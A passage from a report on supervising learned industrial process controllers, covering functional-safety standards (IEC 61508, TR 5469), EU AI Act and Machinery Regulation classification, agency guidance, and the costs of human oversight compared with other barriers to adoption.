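If a neural network decides when to trip the feed, however, it is part of the safety instrumented system (SIS) and has to meet the software requirements for its safety integrity level (SIL). Those requirements are written for software that developers code from a written specification and then check, and a trained network isn't produced that way. The software part of the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 gives little guidance on this. It mentions artificial intelligence as a way to correct faults, and recommends against that use from SIL 2 upwards.

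*Artificial intelligence* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024), which IEC produced jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), is meant to fill the gap. It is a technical report, so it provides information but sets no requirements. It covers AI inside a safety function, AI used to design a safety function, and conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment. The example tank falls under the third case.

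The report sorts AI technology into three classes according to how well engineers can justify it:

- Class I covers technology that engineers can develop and review with existing functional safety standards.
- Class II covers technology for which those standards are not enough, but for which engineers can identify additional methods, such as extra verification, that reduce the risk sufficiently.
- Class III covers technology for which nobody can yet identify such methods.

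A separate scale describes what the AI is used for:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example in a plant |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety system, able to make automatic decisions | A network that decides when to trip the feed |
| A2 | Part of a safety system, without automatic decisions | A network that looks for faults in the trip's sensors |
| B1 | Used only to develop a safety function that can make automatic decisions | A tool that writes the trip's logic |
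| B2 | Used only in development, without such decisions | A tool that suggests test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | The tank's learned controller |
| D | Outside the safety function and sufficiently separated from it | A network that forecasts electricity prices for the accounts office |

The tank's controller belongs at level C because it can change how often the trip has to act. The trip has its own sensor, logic and valve, so the network cannot stop it from working. But the network can cause more demands on the trip, and each demand is another chance for it to fail. The separate equipment therefore doesn't justify classing the controller at level D, as a project might prefer.

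The class is harder to settle because it depends as much on the available methods as on the network. If learning only finds three gains and an engineer sets them in a PID loop, as in Gu's simulation study, the result is ordinary control code and a good candidate for class I. The tank's network of 2,851 parameters could reach class II if somebody proved its limits for every level and inflow and allowed for a worn pump. A large network with dozens of inputs and a memory may belong in class III for now because verification tools cannot yet handle it. These are judgements, and competent engineers could disagree about the second case.

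TR 5469 takes a firmer position on controllers that keep learning. It warns that continuous improvement undermines earlier verification, and that extra data can overemphasise common conditions and neglect rare but critical ones. In the tank example, the network would get slightly better at ordinary inflows every week while gradually losing its ability to handle a surge. The remedies TR 5469 discusses include a supervision function that keeps a system within safe limits, and detectors that switch to another mode. These resemble the filter and the Simplex architecture.

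### The third edition

IEC has been revising the general standard to include these classes. A clause in the draft of part 1, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), applies the standard directly to class I software algorithms, and to class II algorithms only together with additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440. The clause does not cover class III algorithms, although a note allows engineers to apply a SIL to the hardware that runs them. A computer could therefore have a SIL even if the class III network running on it had no way to get one.

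The draft matters much less for a learned controller in the ordinary control layer, because it still deals with safety-related systems. It excludes a system whose required performance is below SIL 1 if that system can meet the tolerable risk alone. But it allows companies to use the standard voluntarily to protect equipment or product, so a plant could apply it to a controller whose failure would cause only financial loss.

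The draft of part 1 also sets minimum levels of independence for verification and validation as well as for audit and assessment, so the people who test a safety system would also need some independence from those who built it. The final draft of part 3, on software, adds requirements for regression testing, according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026). For a network in a safety function, these requirements would support rerunning old test cases after each retraining. The annex on "data driven systems" in part 3 covers software that engineers configure with tables of data, which is an older idea than machine learning.

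None of this is in force yet, and the 2010 edition still applies. Part 3 reached the final approval stage on 1 June 2026, and voting on parts 1, 2, 3 and 5 closed on 13 November. IEC has not published a result. The 61508 Association expects the third edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

TS 22440 appears to be further behind. A joint working group of AI and functional safety specialists is writing it in three parts. Part 2 gives guidance and part 3 gives examples, including conventional safety functions that protect a system with AI, as on the example tank. In April 2026, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) listed part 3 as a committee draft whose comment period had just closed, which normally leaves at least one more round of approval. No part has been published. If IEC 61508 comes out first and keeps the draft's wording, it will formally cover class II networks, but anyone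 who wants to put one in a trip will have to wait for the additional requirements.

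## What do laws and government guidance require?

A functional safety standard binds a plant only where a law, a permit or a contract refers to it. The law applies regardless, and European Union law now includes a regulation written for AI. Britain and the United States mostly apply their general safety laws to learned controllers and publish accompanying advice.

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, covers software that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. The example tank's network fits that description, while a PID formula tuned by an engineer almost certainly doesn't. Most of the Act's requirements apply only to software that counts as high-risk. A learned controller normally counts as high-risk only if it is a "safety component", either in a product that other EU safety law covers, such as a machine or a pressure vessel, or in infrastructure,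 such as a heating supply.

### Purpose or consequence

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026), a component qualifies if its provider (the company that develops it or sells it under its own name) intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. One example is a system that predicts runaway pressure and triggers a shutdown. A component also qualifies if its failure would endanger people or property, whatever the provider intended.

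Saving energy is not a safety purpose, so most of the learned controllers in industrial plants could qualify as safety components only if their failure could be dangerous. The Commission's example is software that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance. It is a safety component if the appliance's design means that a software failure could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or an explosion. Software that only schedules the heating around a family's habits is not a safety component, because its failure leads to discomfort or a higher bill.

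Suppose a manufacturer sells the example tank, its pump and the network as one pressurised unit that needs third-party approval. If the network wrongly stops the pump, the level rises to the trip point. Whether this endangers anybody depends on how far the trip can be relied on to prevent harm, and the draft has no rule for deciding that. It defines endangerment as an increase in hazard and requires more than a theoretical possibility of failure. A network that makes an unchanged trip necessary more often certainly increases the hazard, although the trip still stops nearly all surges. A sensible test would be whether the designers considered how often this network would need the trip when they chose it. The draft names system architecture and an analysis of failure modes as the main evidence, and a proper hazard review already produces both.

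In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, added the purpose test to the Act's definition of a safety component and three paragraphs to Article 6. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the full text. Two of the new paragraphs matter for learned controllers. One excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, automation and similar functions. The other includes them again if their failure would endanger health and safety, but it doesn't mention property, although the definition does. Read literally, the class includes an optimiser whose failure could burn an operator but not one whose failure could only wreck a pump. The legislators may not have intended this difference.

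The draft guidelines predate these amendments and are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow them. The consultation closed on 23 July. In early September, the European Commission's web page *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* still described them as a draft, and no final version appears to have been published since. The Commission plans to adopt one by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance-software company.

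### The infrastructure examples

The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* summarises the draft's three conditions for classing an infrastructure system as high-risk. The system must be a safety component. It must help to manage or operate critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. And a government must have designated the organisation using it as a "critical entity". The same software can therefore be high-risk at one heating company but not at a smaller one that has not been designated. An operator does not have to tell its suppliers that it has been designated, but it can use its purchasing documents to require compliance with the high-risk rules.

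Chemical production is not on the list, so a butadiene column does not qualify by this route. For the sectors that are listed, the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples, sorts systems like this:

| System | High-risk? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusts traffic lights to the traffic | Yes | Direct effect on road safety |
| Analyses traffic flow | No | Doesn't itself trigger changes |
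| Senses pressure in a drinking-water network | Yes | Meets the definition of a safety component |
| Predicts maintenance needs of a gas pipeline | No | Separate safety systems keep working |
| Patrols a heating plant as a robot | No | Can detect problems but not intervene |
| Detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load, stability or shutdown | Yes | Supports critical functions |
| Detects anomalies in grid data for an operator to check | No | Only enriches the operator's decision |
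| Forecasts grid imbalances | No | No direct link to harm, though errors can affect stability |

None of the example systems for water, gas, heating or electricity operates a valve, pump or boiler. The traffic-light system is the closest to a learned controller, and it counts as high-risk because it acts directly on the traffic. In the gas pipeline example, separate safety systems are a reason for exclusion from the high-risk category, which suggests that a controller in a plant with an independent trip may also be excluded.

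The Act's explanation doesn't settle the matter either. *Recital 55*, as reproduced by DATUREX, describes safety components of infrastructure as those that directly protect its physical integrity, or people and property, but aren't needed for it to function. That description fits an emergency button better than a controller that runs the boilers all day.

Suppose a city's heating company, designated as critical, installs a controller like the one in the German research factory. The controller's purpose is to cut costs, which by itself would keep it outside the class. But the new paragraph on dangerous failures applies to the whole Act, and it might cover a failure that overheated the supply or left a hospital without heat. If a rule-based fallback takes over automatically and separate devices limit the temperature, the company has a good argument that a failure would endanger nobody. It should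 write down that argument before installation, because the examples don't settle the question and an inspector could disagree.

### Does an operator in the loop change the class?

The European Commission holds that human involvement does not take a system out of the high-risk class, because classification depends on the system's intended purpose. Having a person approve each action does not change that purpose. The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so such oversight cannot exempt a system from the Act's requirements. A controller therefore belongs to the same class whether it runs in advisory mode or in closed loop.

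A provider can still claim an exemption for infrastructure software that does a narrow procedural task, prepares for a later assessment or improves work a person has already finished. How people use the system may help show that the exemption applies. The provider must document its reasoning and register the system. Choosing a setpoint for a pump hardly fits any of the exempt categories. McCann FitzGerald expects the exemption to matter little for infrastructure, because a system that directly protects a network does more than a supporting task.

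The position is reasonable for learned controllers because operators can easily approve recommendations out of habit. But it seems inconsistent with some of the Commission's own examples. Software that spots anomalies in grid data is outside the class partly because an operator checks the anomalies, and a warning system for outages is outside partly because it doesn't act by itself. One could reconcile the two by saying that these systems have a different function from those inside the class, rather than the same function with a person added. A vendor could use that argument for almost any advisory controller, so the final guidelines should explain when it no longer applies.

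### What the Act requires of oversight

If a controller is high-risk, Article 14 requires its provider to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice anomalies;
- stay aware that people tend to rely too much on automatic output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse what it has done;
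- stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

None of this requires a person to approve each action. The measures have to match the risk, the context and the controller's autonomy, so an operator who watches and can intervene may be enough. But on the tank, a button that only halts the network would leave the pump at its last speed while the inflow rose, so reaching a safe state also takes a fallback controller. Oversight that depends on an operator diagnosing a fault within 200 seconds is also hard to call effective.

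Under Article 26, the deployer, here the plant, must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority is especially important in a control room like the one at Yokkaichi, where operators phoned a manager before deciding whether to stop the controller. The plant must also monitor the system, make sure any input data it controls are relevant, and inform workers before using the system at their workplace. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. It must keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, which for the tank, with a decision every ten seconds, would cover about 1.6 million decisions.

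These articles concern the running system. The provider's conformity assessment covers the controller before sale, including its accuracy, robustness and risk management. For infrastructure, the provider carries out this assessment itself. According to the European Union, biometric systems are currently the only listed high-risk use for which it needs to approve outside assessors. A controller for a critical gas network could therefore meet the Act's requirements without an independent person examining its control law.

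Retraining can require a new assessment if it amounts to a substantial modification. For systems that keep learning, the Act exempts changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment. A controller that learns one gain within a proven range, as in the tank example, should fit this exemption well. A network whose weights can all change would fit it only if the provider had shown in advance what the changes could do.

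### When the plant becomes the provider

A plant that deploys an AI system can take on the provider's duties without selling anything. According to the European Commission, this happens when a deployer substantially modifies a high-risk system, or changes the intended purpose of one that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

Suppose the tank's vendor supplies the neural network to save electricity, and the plant later counts it as a barrier against overfilling to justify a cheaper trip. The plant has then given the neural network a safety purpose. If the tank is part of a regulated product or a critical network, the plant may become the provider of a high-risk system while knowing little about how it was trained.

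The amended Act obliges the original provider to help in such cases by providing technical documents, information on known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The obligation does not apply if the provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one. Vendors have an obvious reason to put that statement in every contract, so a buyer who might want to rely on the controller for protection should negotiate before signing.

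A controller's intended purpose also depends on what the provider writes in its sales material and manual. A disclaimer doesn't help if the rest of the presentation promotes a high-risk use. If a brochure promises that a controller prevents dangerous overpressure, the provider can't easily claim in the manual that it only saves energy.

### The postponed dates

Regulation 2026/1744 postponed the high-risk requirements because the standards that explain how to meet them, and the national authorities that enforce them, were not ready. The dates that matter for a plant are now:

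| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 replaces the Machinery Directive |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements for infrastructure and the Act's other listed uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements for AI in regulated products; deadline for the matching machinery requirements |

Systems already in use before the relevant date stay exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers the type and model, so a provider that lawfully sold or installed one unit before the date can go on supplying identical units afterwards without new obligations. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case.

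It isn't clear how this applies to learned controllers. Two valves from the same production line are the same model, but two networks trained with the same algorithm for different columns have different control laws. The vendor will prefer to call the networks one model. An inspector could reasonably reply that different weights make a different model, for the same reason that retrained weights need management of change. The regulation doesn't define a significant change of design in terms of weights.

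In the meantime, the exemption discourages plants from retraining old networks, because a plant that retrains one to match a changed process may lose the exemption and have to meet the new requirements. Processes drift regardless, so the plant should still retrain when necessary and ask the authority how it will treat the change.

### Machines and "self-evolving behaviour"

Regulation 2026/1744 also moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's list of product laws. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A, but for those in Section B, the product law has to contain the requirements. The change spares manufacturers separate assessments under two laws, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a briefing from a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe. The Commission must write matching AI requirements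 into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. For the eighteen months before then, that regulation's existing safety requirements apply to machines that contain AI.

The matching requirements must reflect the Act's rules on human oversight, risk management, accuracy and logs, among others. They do not have to reflect Article 26, so a plant that buys a machine with a high-risk network will have no duties under that article. Ordinary workplace-safety law still requires the plant to train its operators and maintain the machine.

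There is still disagreement over who must assess such a network before the machine goes on sale. The Machinery Regulation requires an outside body, called a notified body, to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, as well as such systems built into a machine. The regulation doesn't define the quoted phrase, and most networks in industrial use are frozen, meaning they no longer learn, so it is unclear whether the requirement covers them.

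On the narrow reading, behaviour evolves by itself only if the system keeps learning after sale, which is what the words normally mean. Elsewhere the regulation requires manufacturers to consider hazards from a machine's intended evolution after it reaches the market, which makes little sense for a network that no longer learns. The Commission's original 2021 proposal also covered AI systems in safety functions generally, but the legislators replaced that with the present wording.

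On the broad reading, the rule covers behaviour produced by machine learning, even if training ended at the factory. This reading fits the reasons for the rule better, although the wording favours the narrow one. The legislators justified outside assessment by citing problems such as opacity and dependence on data, and a frozen network has both. On the narrow reading, the rule would also apply to very few products, because few manufacturers would want to sell an emergency stop that keeps learning after it is sold.

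For now, a frozen network in a device that detects people will probably need a notified body on either reading of the regulation. Such devices are on a further list of products in the regulation, as are logic units for safety functions. Manufacturers of these products may do the assessment themselves only if they apply official European standards that cover all the relevant requirements. EUROGIP reports that no such standards on AI are available yet under the Machinery Regulation. Manufacturers may use the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but those have been delayed, which was a main reason for postponing the Act. Once suitable standards exist, the narrow reading would let the device's manufacturer do the assessment itself.

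In the European Commission's draft, a safety component on either list is high-risk even if the manufacturer is allowed to assess it alone and chooses to do so. A frozen network in a safety function that is on neither list would not need assessment by a notified body and would not be high-risk, unless the broad reading is right.

### Advice from cyber-security agencies

In December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC published joint guidance with agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain. The guidance is advice rather than law. It is more relevant to the daily operation of a learned controller than the AI Act is, because it covers AI in industrial control systems whether or not the AI is a safety component.

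Its most demanding recommendation is to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. If read as a ban, this would rule out the closed-loop controllers at Yokkaichi and Fadhili and the example tank's network. It could also be read as a preference, in which case the plant would have to explain why a person cannot approve each action and what protects the process instead. That requirement is fair, and a plant with an advisory trial, a filter and an independent trip can meet it.

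The agencies also advise plants to test AI away from the production system and to set thresholds for returning to control without AI. A useful threshold is one that software can check, because a vague one such as "abnormal behaviour" would leave the decision to whoever is on shift. For the tank, the threshold might be a level above 2.5 m for more than a minute, or a loss of the inflow reading.

Finally, the agencies want humans to remain responsible for functional safety, so a plant can't defend itself to an investigator by saying that the network chose the valve position. Some safety functions can still be automated, and on the tank it would be dangerous to replace the automatic trip with an operator.

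### The nuclear regulators and HSE

In September 2024 the nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It sets out principles and creates no new requirements. The regulators expect stronger safeguards when a failure would have more serious consequences or the AI has more autonomy.

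This approach handles the move from advisory mode to closed loop better than the Commission's draft does. The move leaves a controller's EU class unchanged, but it gives the controller more autonomy and so should require more evidence. Engineers at Yokkaichi acted on the same idea when they required six months in advisory mode before closing the loop. However, the paper gives no failure rate or number of test hours, so a plant still has to justify its own figures.

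HSE regulates AI through Britain's existing health and safety law. It expects employers to assess the risks, including cyber attack, of any use of AI that affects health and safety, and to reduce them so far as is reasonably practicable. The duty covers a steam-saving controller as well as a safety device, and it doesn't depend on the definition of a safety component. But the employer has to work out what is sufficient, and may find out only after an incident that an inspector disagrees.

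The American process safety rule similarly requires management of change for hazardous processes. None of these authorities requires a particular test of a learned controller.

### Two controllers compared

A chemical plant in the EU might buy two learned systems in 2029. One adjusts valves on a butadiene column in closed loop to save steam, with an independent trip and relief valves as backup. The other is a frozen network in the camera system of a drum-filling robot, and it stops the robot when a person comes too close.

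The column controller has no safety purpose, and chemical plants are not on the AI Act's infrastructure list. The controller could still be high-risk if it were a component of pressure equipment that needs third-party approval and if its failure would endanger people. The plant's hazard review has to rule this out. If it does, the Act requires almost nothing specific to this controller. The plant must take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, but staff need not reach a particular level. The substantial duties come from major-accident law. If the site holds enough butadiene, that law requires a safety management system that covers modifications.

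The robot's network is a safety component by purpose, and it belongs to a device that detects people.

| Who checks | Steam-saving controller on the column | Network that stops the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor or manufacturer | Must decide whether the controller is high-risk; tests beyond that depend on the contract | Must assess the risks, prepare the technical documents and declare that the product conforms |
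| Notified body | No role | Must assess the network if it counts as self-evolving, or if official standards don't cover it |
| Plant owner | Must review hazards and approve the change | Must install and use the machine as instructed, and check that it is safe in its actual place |
| Operators | Supervise as the plant's own procedures require | Follow the oversight measures that the manufacturer provides |
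| Authorities | Major-hazard inspectors can ask for the safety documents | Market surveillance authorities can examine the product; workplace inspectors can examine its use |

The law requires a more thorough check of the robot's network than of the column controller, even though the network may act only a few times a week and the controller moves valves all day. This is defensible as long as the trip and the relief valves can handle whatever the column controller does. It also means that the plant's process engineer may be the only person outside the vendor who examines the controller's control law, and no AI-specific law requires the engineer to do so.

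## What does supervision cost, and does the cost hold back adoption?

A process engineer who spends four months examining a control law can't use that time to improve anything else in the plant. No plant appears to have published what it spends on supervising a learned controller, so any estimate has to start from assumptions.

### Pricing the checks

For a column like the one at Yokkaichi, where operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes, we assume that an operator costs €60 an hour and an engineer €100, and that a full-time employee works 1,800 hours a year. We also assume that each adjustment takes an operator two minutes, whether the operator works it out alone or checks the controller's recommendation.

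A year has 8,760 hours, so staffing one control-room post all year takes about 4.9 people. An adjustment every 15 minutes adds up to 35,040 adjustments a year. At two minutes each, they take 1,168 hours, or about 0.65 of one person's working year.

| Check | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering review before use | 600 engineer hours (assumed) | €60,000 once |
| Approvals during six months of advisory mode | 584 operator hours | €35,000 once |
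| Outside assessment | Fixed fee (assumed) | €20,000 once |
| Periodic revalidation | 150 engineer hours a year (assumed) | €15,000 a year |
| Watching, by a crew already on shift | 3 minutes an hour (assumed), or 438 hours a year | €26,000 a year |
| Watching, from a dedicated post | 8,760 hours a year | €526,000 a year |

The two ways of watching differ by a factor of 20, which matters more than any plausible error in the other rows.

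The assumed 150 engineering hours for a single learned controller are the least certain figure. Lademann and colleagues say that building and validating a detailed simulator takes substantial effort, and that retraining generally means searching for good training settings again. For conventional advanced control, which is mostly MPC, Dhaliwal reports in *Making APC Work* that the responsible engineers spend 15 to 20% of their working time on it, which Dhaliwal considers too little. That is 270 to 360 hours a year per engineer, often for several controllers, so many conventional controllers get less than the 150 hours assumed here.

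Outside assessment could cost far more if the EU's AI Act classed the controller as high-risk. DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%* (2021) reports that compliance was estimated to cost 17% of the investment in an AI system, or about €30,000 a year for an average product, including human oversight. CEPS (2021), a research institute that co-wrote the Commission study, later stressed that the full 17% applies only to companies that don't already meet any of the requirements. It estimated that a new quality-management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year. These estimates are for the Act as first proposed, and a steam-saving controller with an independent trip will usually fall outside the high-risk class.

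### A large saving and a small one

Suppose that the learned controller replaces manual adjustment and saves energy worth $E$ euros a year, and that operators then spend $H$ hours a year on it. The review and the outside assessment cost €80,000 together, or €16,000 a year over five years. Revalidation adds €15,000. The yearly gain in euros is then

$$E+60\,(1168-H)-31{,}000.$$

The six months of advisory mode add no extra hours here, because operators would have spent the same two minutes adjusting the valves by hand. If the learned controller replaced an automatic one, all 584 hours would be extra.

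With assumed energy savings of €400,000 for one loop and €20,000 for another, the results are:

| Supervision | Operator hours a year | Gain, large saving | Gain, small saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves every action | 1,168 | €369,000 | −€11,000 |
| The existing crew watches | 438 | €413,000 | €33,000 |
| A dedicated post watches | 8,760 | −€87,000 | −€467,000 |

If a person approves every action, the plant loses the labour saving but keeps the energy saving. Permanent approval reduces the gain from the loop with the large saving by only about a tenth, so a cautious plant could stay in advisory mode for years and still do well. With a dedicated watcher, even this loop loses money, and it would be profitable only if its energy saving exceeded about €487,000 a year.

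Whether the loop with the small saving makes money depends on what the freed operator time is worth. Running it in closed loop frees 730 operator hours a year, or five minutes in every hour, but a plant can't cut five minutes an hour from its payroll. Unless operators use at least a quarter of the freed time for work the plant would otherwise have paid for, the loop loses money under every kind of supervision.

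However, wages may understate the value of that time where a plant can't hire. In the release with Yokogawa on ENEOS Materials' adoption of its controller, the company's head of production technology cited the retirement of experienced staff.

Sharing a review among several similar units also lowers the cost for each. The chemical company Evonik wants to validate autonomous control at a plant of a type it runs in several places, according to Chemical Processing's *What Does It Take to Deploy Autonomous Control in a Chemical Plant?* If four columns could share one review and one outside assessment, the yearly cost for each would fall from €31,000 to €19,000, and the small saving would then just cover the cost of permanent approval. But the columns would have to be similar enough to use the same control law, since a network trained separately for each one needs its own review.

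The staff time needed for approvals rises quickly as decisions become more frequent. The controller in the German heating network makes a decision every three minutes. If each approval took two minutes, approving every decision would take 5,840 hours a year, the work of 3.2 full-time staff.

### Savings compared with what?

The owner and the vendor at Yokkaichi claim a 40% steam saving over manual control, and the vendor at Fadhili claims 10 to 15% with no stated baseline. Google and Trane found savings of 9% and 13% over well-tuned rules, and the learned controller in the German heating network cost more to run than the rule-based one. The plants differ, but one would expect this pattern if some of the larger savings came from automation in general.

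The difference can decide whether the savings cover the cost of supervision. Suppose the column with the large saving used €1 million of steam a year under manual control, and that a well-tuned conventional controller would have cut that by 30%. The learned controller's 40% cut then adds €100,000 rather than €400,000. It also saves no extra labour, because the conventional controller would have made the adjustments too. Permanent approval would cost €70,000 a year and the other checks €31,000, leaving a loss of about €1,000. If the learned controller ran in closed loop and needed no more watching than the conventional one, the gain would be about €62,000 after paying for the advisory months.

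Manual control was the right baseline at Yokkaichi because conventional control had failed there. But the 40% figure is not a sound basis for the business case of a plant that has never seriously tried MPC.

Other benefits are harder to price. The companies say the controller eliminated off-spec product and manual inputs and reduced mental stress, but they published no before-and-after figures for off-spec product or stress. Avoiding off-spec product could be worth more than the steam saved, so a buyer would want to know how much off-spec product the column used to make.

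### How often do plants switch controllers off?

A controller saves nothing while it is off. No one has published counts of how often learned controllers are off, but plants have decades of experience with conventional advanced control.

Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* (2006) cites a Shell survey in which controllers ran 86% of the time on average, and a study of ethylene plants in which they ran 77% of the time. At 77%, a controller is off for about 2,000 hours a year. The article also says that 25% of applications fail within months and another 40% fail within about three years because they lack support and monitoring. An older article in Control Global reports that without regular maintenance, about 65% of projects are switched off by their second or third year. Since 25 and 40 add up to 65, the two articles may rely on the same source.

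Other figures are rougher still. In *Audit your APC applications*, the consultant Friedman claimed that half of all applications don't work. McKinsey's *The potential of advanced process controls in energy and materials* says that in some cases companies have activated or optimised fewer than 10% of their installed applications. According to Honeywell's *How to cut your advanced process control costs* (2019), a survey of users found that benefits fall by 30 to 50% within three years.

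Most of these figures come from people who sell maintenance, monitoring or advice, and some are 20 years old, so they can't give a reliable failure rate for 2026. But in all of them, the benefits shrink when nobody looks after the controller.

Boder's *Switching off*, which draws on his 39 years in the industry, describes operators who turn a controller off because its model no longer matches the plant, because it ignores a limit they care about, or because their shift missed the training. Some prefer to run the unit themselves. When one part of a large controller works badly, operators tend to switch off all of it.

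The cost of watching the controller is not among these reasons. Addressing several of them would take more supervision, by engineers rather than operators. Training is especially cheap. A one-day course for the five people who fill one post costs about €2,400 in wages at the assumed rate.

Upkeep is a harder decision. If neglect cuts a controller's benefit by 40%, spending €15,000 a year to prevent that preserves €160,000 on the loop with the large saving but only €8,000 on the loop with the small one. A plant may therefore be right to let controllers with small savings deteriorate, although not installing them would have been more sensible.

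A controller can also be running and do nothing useful. Boder was once called to a refinery whose optimiser had been off for some time. He found that the operators had gradually narrowed the limits on flows, temperatures and pressures until there was almost nothing left to optimise. On the tank, a supervisory controller allowed to choose level targets only between 1.99 and 2.01 m could run 100% of the time and contribute nothing. Dhaliwal makes the same point about managers who track only whether a controller is on.

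Learned controllers may do worse because operators can't follow their reasoning. In Chemical Processing's *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control*, Brian Ashcraft, a process engineer at Dow, says that an operator who can't explain something "is obligated to turn it off". He was talking about AI advisers attached to conventional controllers, but the argument applies at least as strongly to a neural network that moves the valves itself.

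### What companies say holds them back

Closed-loop AI is still uncommon in industry. In an IoT Analytics (2026) survey of 120 senior people at process manufacturers, 78% said their companies used conventional advanced process control and 38% said they were exploring AI to optimise operations. The analysts describe actual deployment of AI as low. In a broader Deloitte survey of manufacturers, 18% reported physical AI or closed-loop systems, a category that can include robots. In *Accelerating Industrial AI in 2026*, the software vendor HiveMQ reports that only 7% of respondents' companies had embedded AI in most core processes.

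Plants look more autonomous in a survey of 400 energy and chemical executives and plant managers, commissioned by the equipment maker Schneider Electric. *Global Autonomous Adoption* (Soyka, 2026) reports that they rated their own operations at 3.52 out of 5 for autonomy on average. The rating covers autonomous operations of all kinds, so it doesn't show how many plants let a learned controller move a valve, and neither do the other three surveys.

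The same survey has the most relevant list of barriers:

| Barrier | Share of respondents who named it |
|---|---|
| High upfront costs | 34% |
| Legacy systems | 30% |
| Resistance to AI | 27% |
| Cyber-security concerns | 26% |
| Regulatory uncertainty | 25% |

In the United States, nearly 60% of respondents named upfront costs. The cost of supervision is not among the five, but that is weak evidence that it doesn't matter. The published results don't show whether the questionnaire offered it as an answer, and respondents may have counted engineering review under upfront costs.

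Other evidence also ranks supervision low among the obstacles to adoption. HiveMQ's respondents named data quality and the difficulty of connecting old systems. Control Global's *Why industrial AI adoption stalls and how to unstick it* (2026) reports that the audience at a Yokogawa conference most often described the obstacles as "fear, trust and context". One panellist there estimated that only about 30% of trials lead to use at scale. In *Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority*, written for Honeywell, Ford (2026) says that adoption depends as much on operators' trust as on technical capability. Vendors have some reason to blame a lack of trust rather than their products.

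Ashcraft said Dow had not given its AI adviser to operators because the cost was "fairly prohibitive versus the value it currently delivers". The objection seems to be about the product's price and value, not the cost of supervising it.

On this evidence, trust, data, integration and upfront cost seem to be bigger barriers to adoption than the cost of supervision. A shortage of maintenance skills is probably a bigger barrier too, though this is an inference from practitioners' accounts of how conventional controllers decay. Liability is hard to rank because the closest item on the executives' list, regulatory uncertainty, also covers much else.

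A crew that doesn't trust a controller will want to approve more of its actions, which raises the cost of supervision. Control Global reports that Yoshiro Sakura, production technology manager at Yokkaichi, said the long advisory period helped operators understand and trust the model. At the assumed rates, six months of approvals cost at most €35,000, which is little to pay for removing a major barrier to adoption.

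A recent Finnish market survey by Advania, an IT company, found that AI helps to monitor industrial networks and plan changes to them, while people make the decisions. According to ETN, a Finnish electronics publication, Advania's Timo Lindfors knew of no industrial site in the country where AI changes the network without human approval. This may not show stronger resistance to AI, because many critical sites already require a second expert to check changes made by people.

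But the survey covers the management of networks that connect industrial equipment, not process control, and ETN gives no sample size. A faulty network change can stop a whole plant, so it makes sense for an expert to spend an hour on it. That reasoning doesn't apply to a controller that chooses a valve setting every 15 minutes.

Slow adoption of learned controllers doesn't need a special explanation, because conventional advanced control was adopted slowly too. *Earning The Right To Close The Loop in Industrial AI* (itotinsider) reports that it took almost 30 years to go from an interesting idea to a trusted closed-loop optimiser. That was the case even though operators could, at least in principle, read the models in those controllers.

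### Does supervision remove the reason to automate?

Critics of mandatory supervision argue that a controller that needs constant human attention has not automated anything. The costs support this argument where supervision requires a dedicated watcher or approval of frequent decisions, and where the main benefit of automation is having fewer people on site. Aker BP's Yggdrasil oil and gas project, more than 150 km off Norway, will have two normally unmanned platforms. If each future AI application on them needed its own watcher, the project would lose much of the saving.

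The opposing view is that operators are already in the control room, answering alarms and running the rest of the unit, whether or not one loop uses a neural network. On the example column, a controller that needs three minutes of attention an hour replaces manual work that took eight minutes. Yggdrasil also supports this view. The three platforms will share an onshore control room in Stavanger, and Gerhard Koch of Siemens Energy, a supplier to the project, writes in POWER that human operators should keep final authority over industrial AI. Production is due to start in 2027, so there is no operating record yet.

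For a single slow loop in a staffed control room, the second view is clearly right. It becomes less convincing as controllers accumulate. At three minutes an hour each, 20 of them would fill an operator's entire shift. Upsets are worse because the work arrives all at once: if a change in feed disturbs ten loops and each needs five minutes, the operator has 50 minutes of work to do immediately. The plant must then add staff, accept less supervision or rely more on automatic protection. (Whether three minutes an hour of watching would catch a bad controller is a separate question, and the experiments on monitoring give reason to doubt it.)

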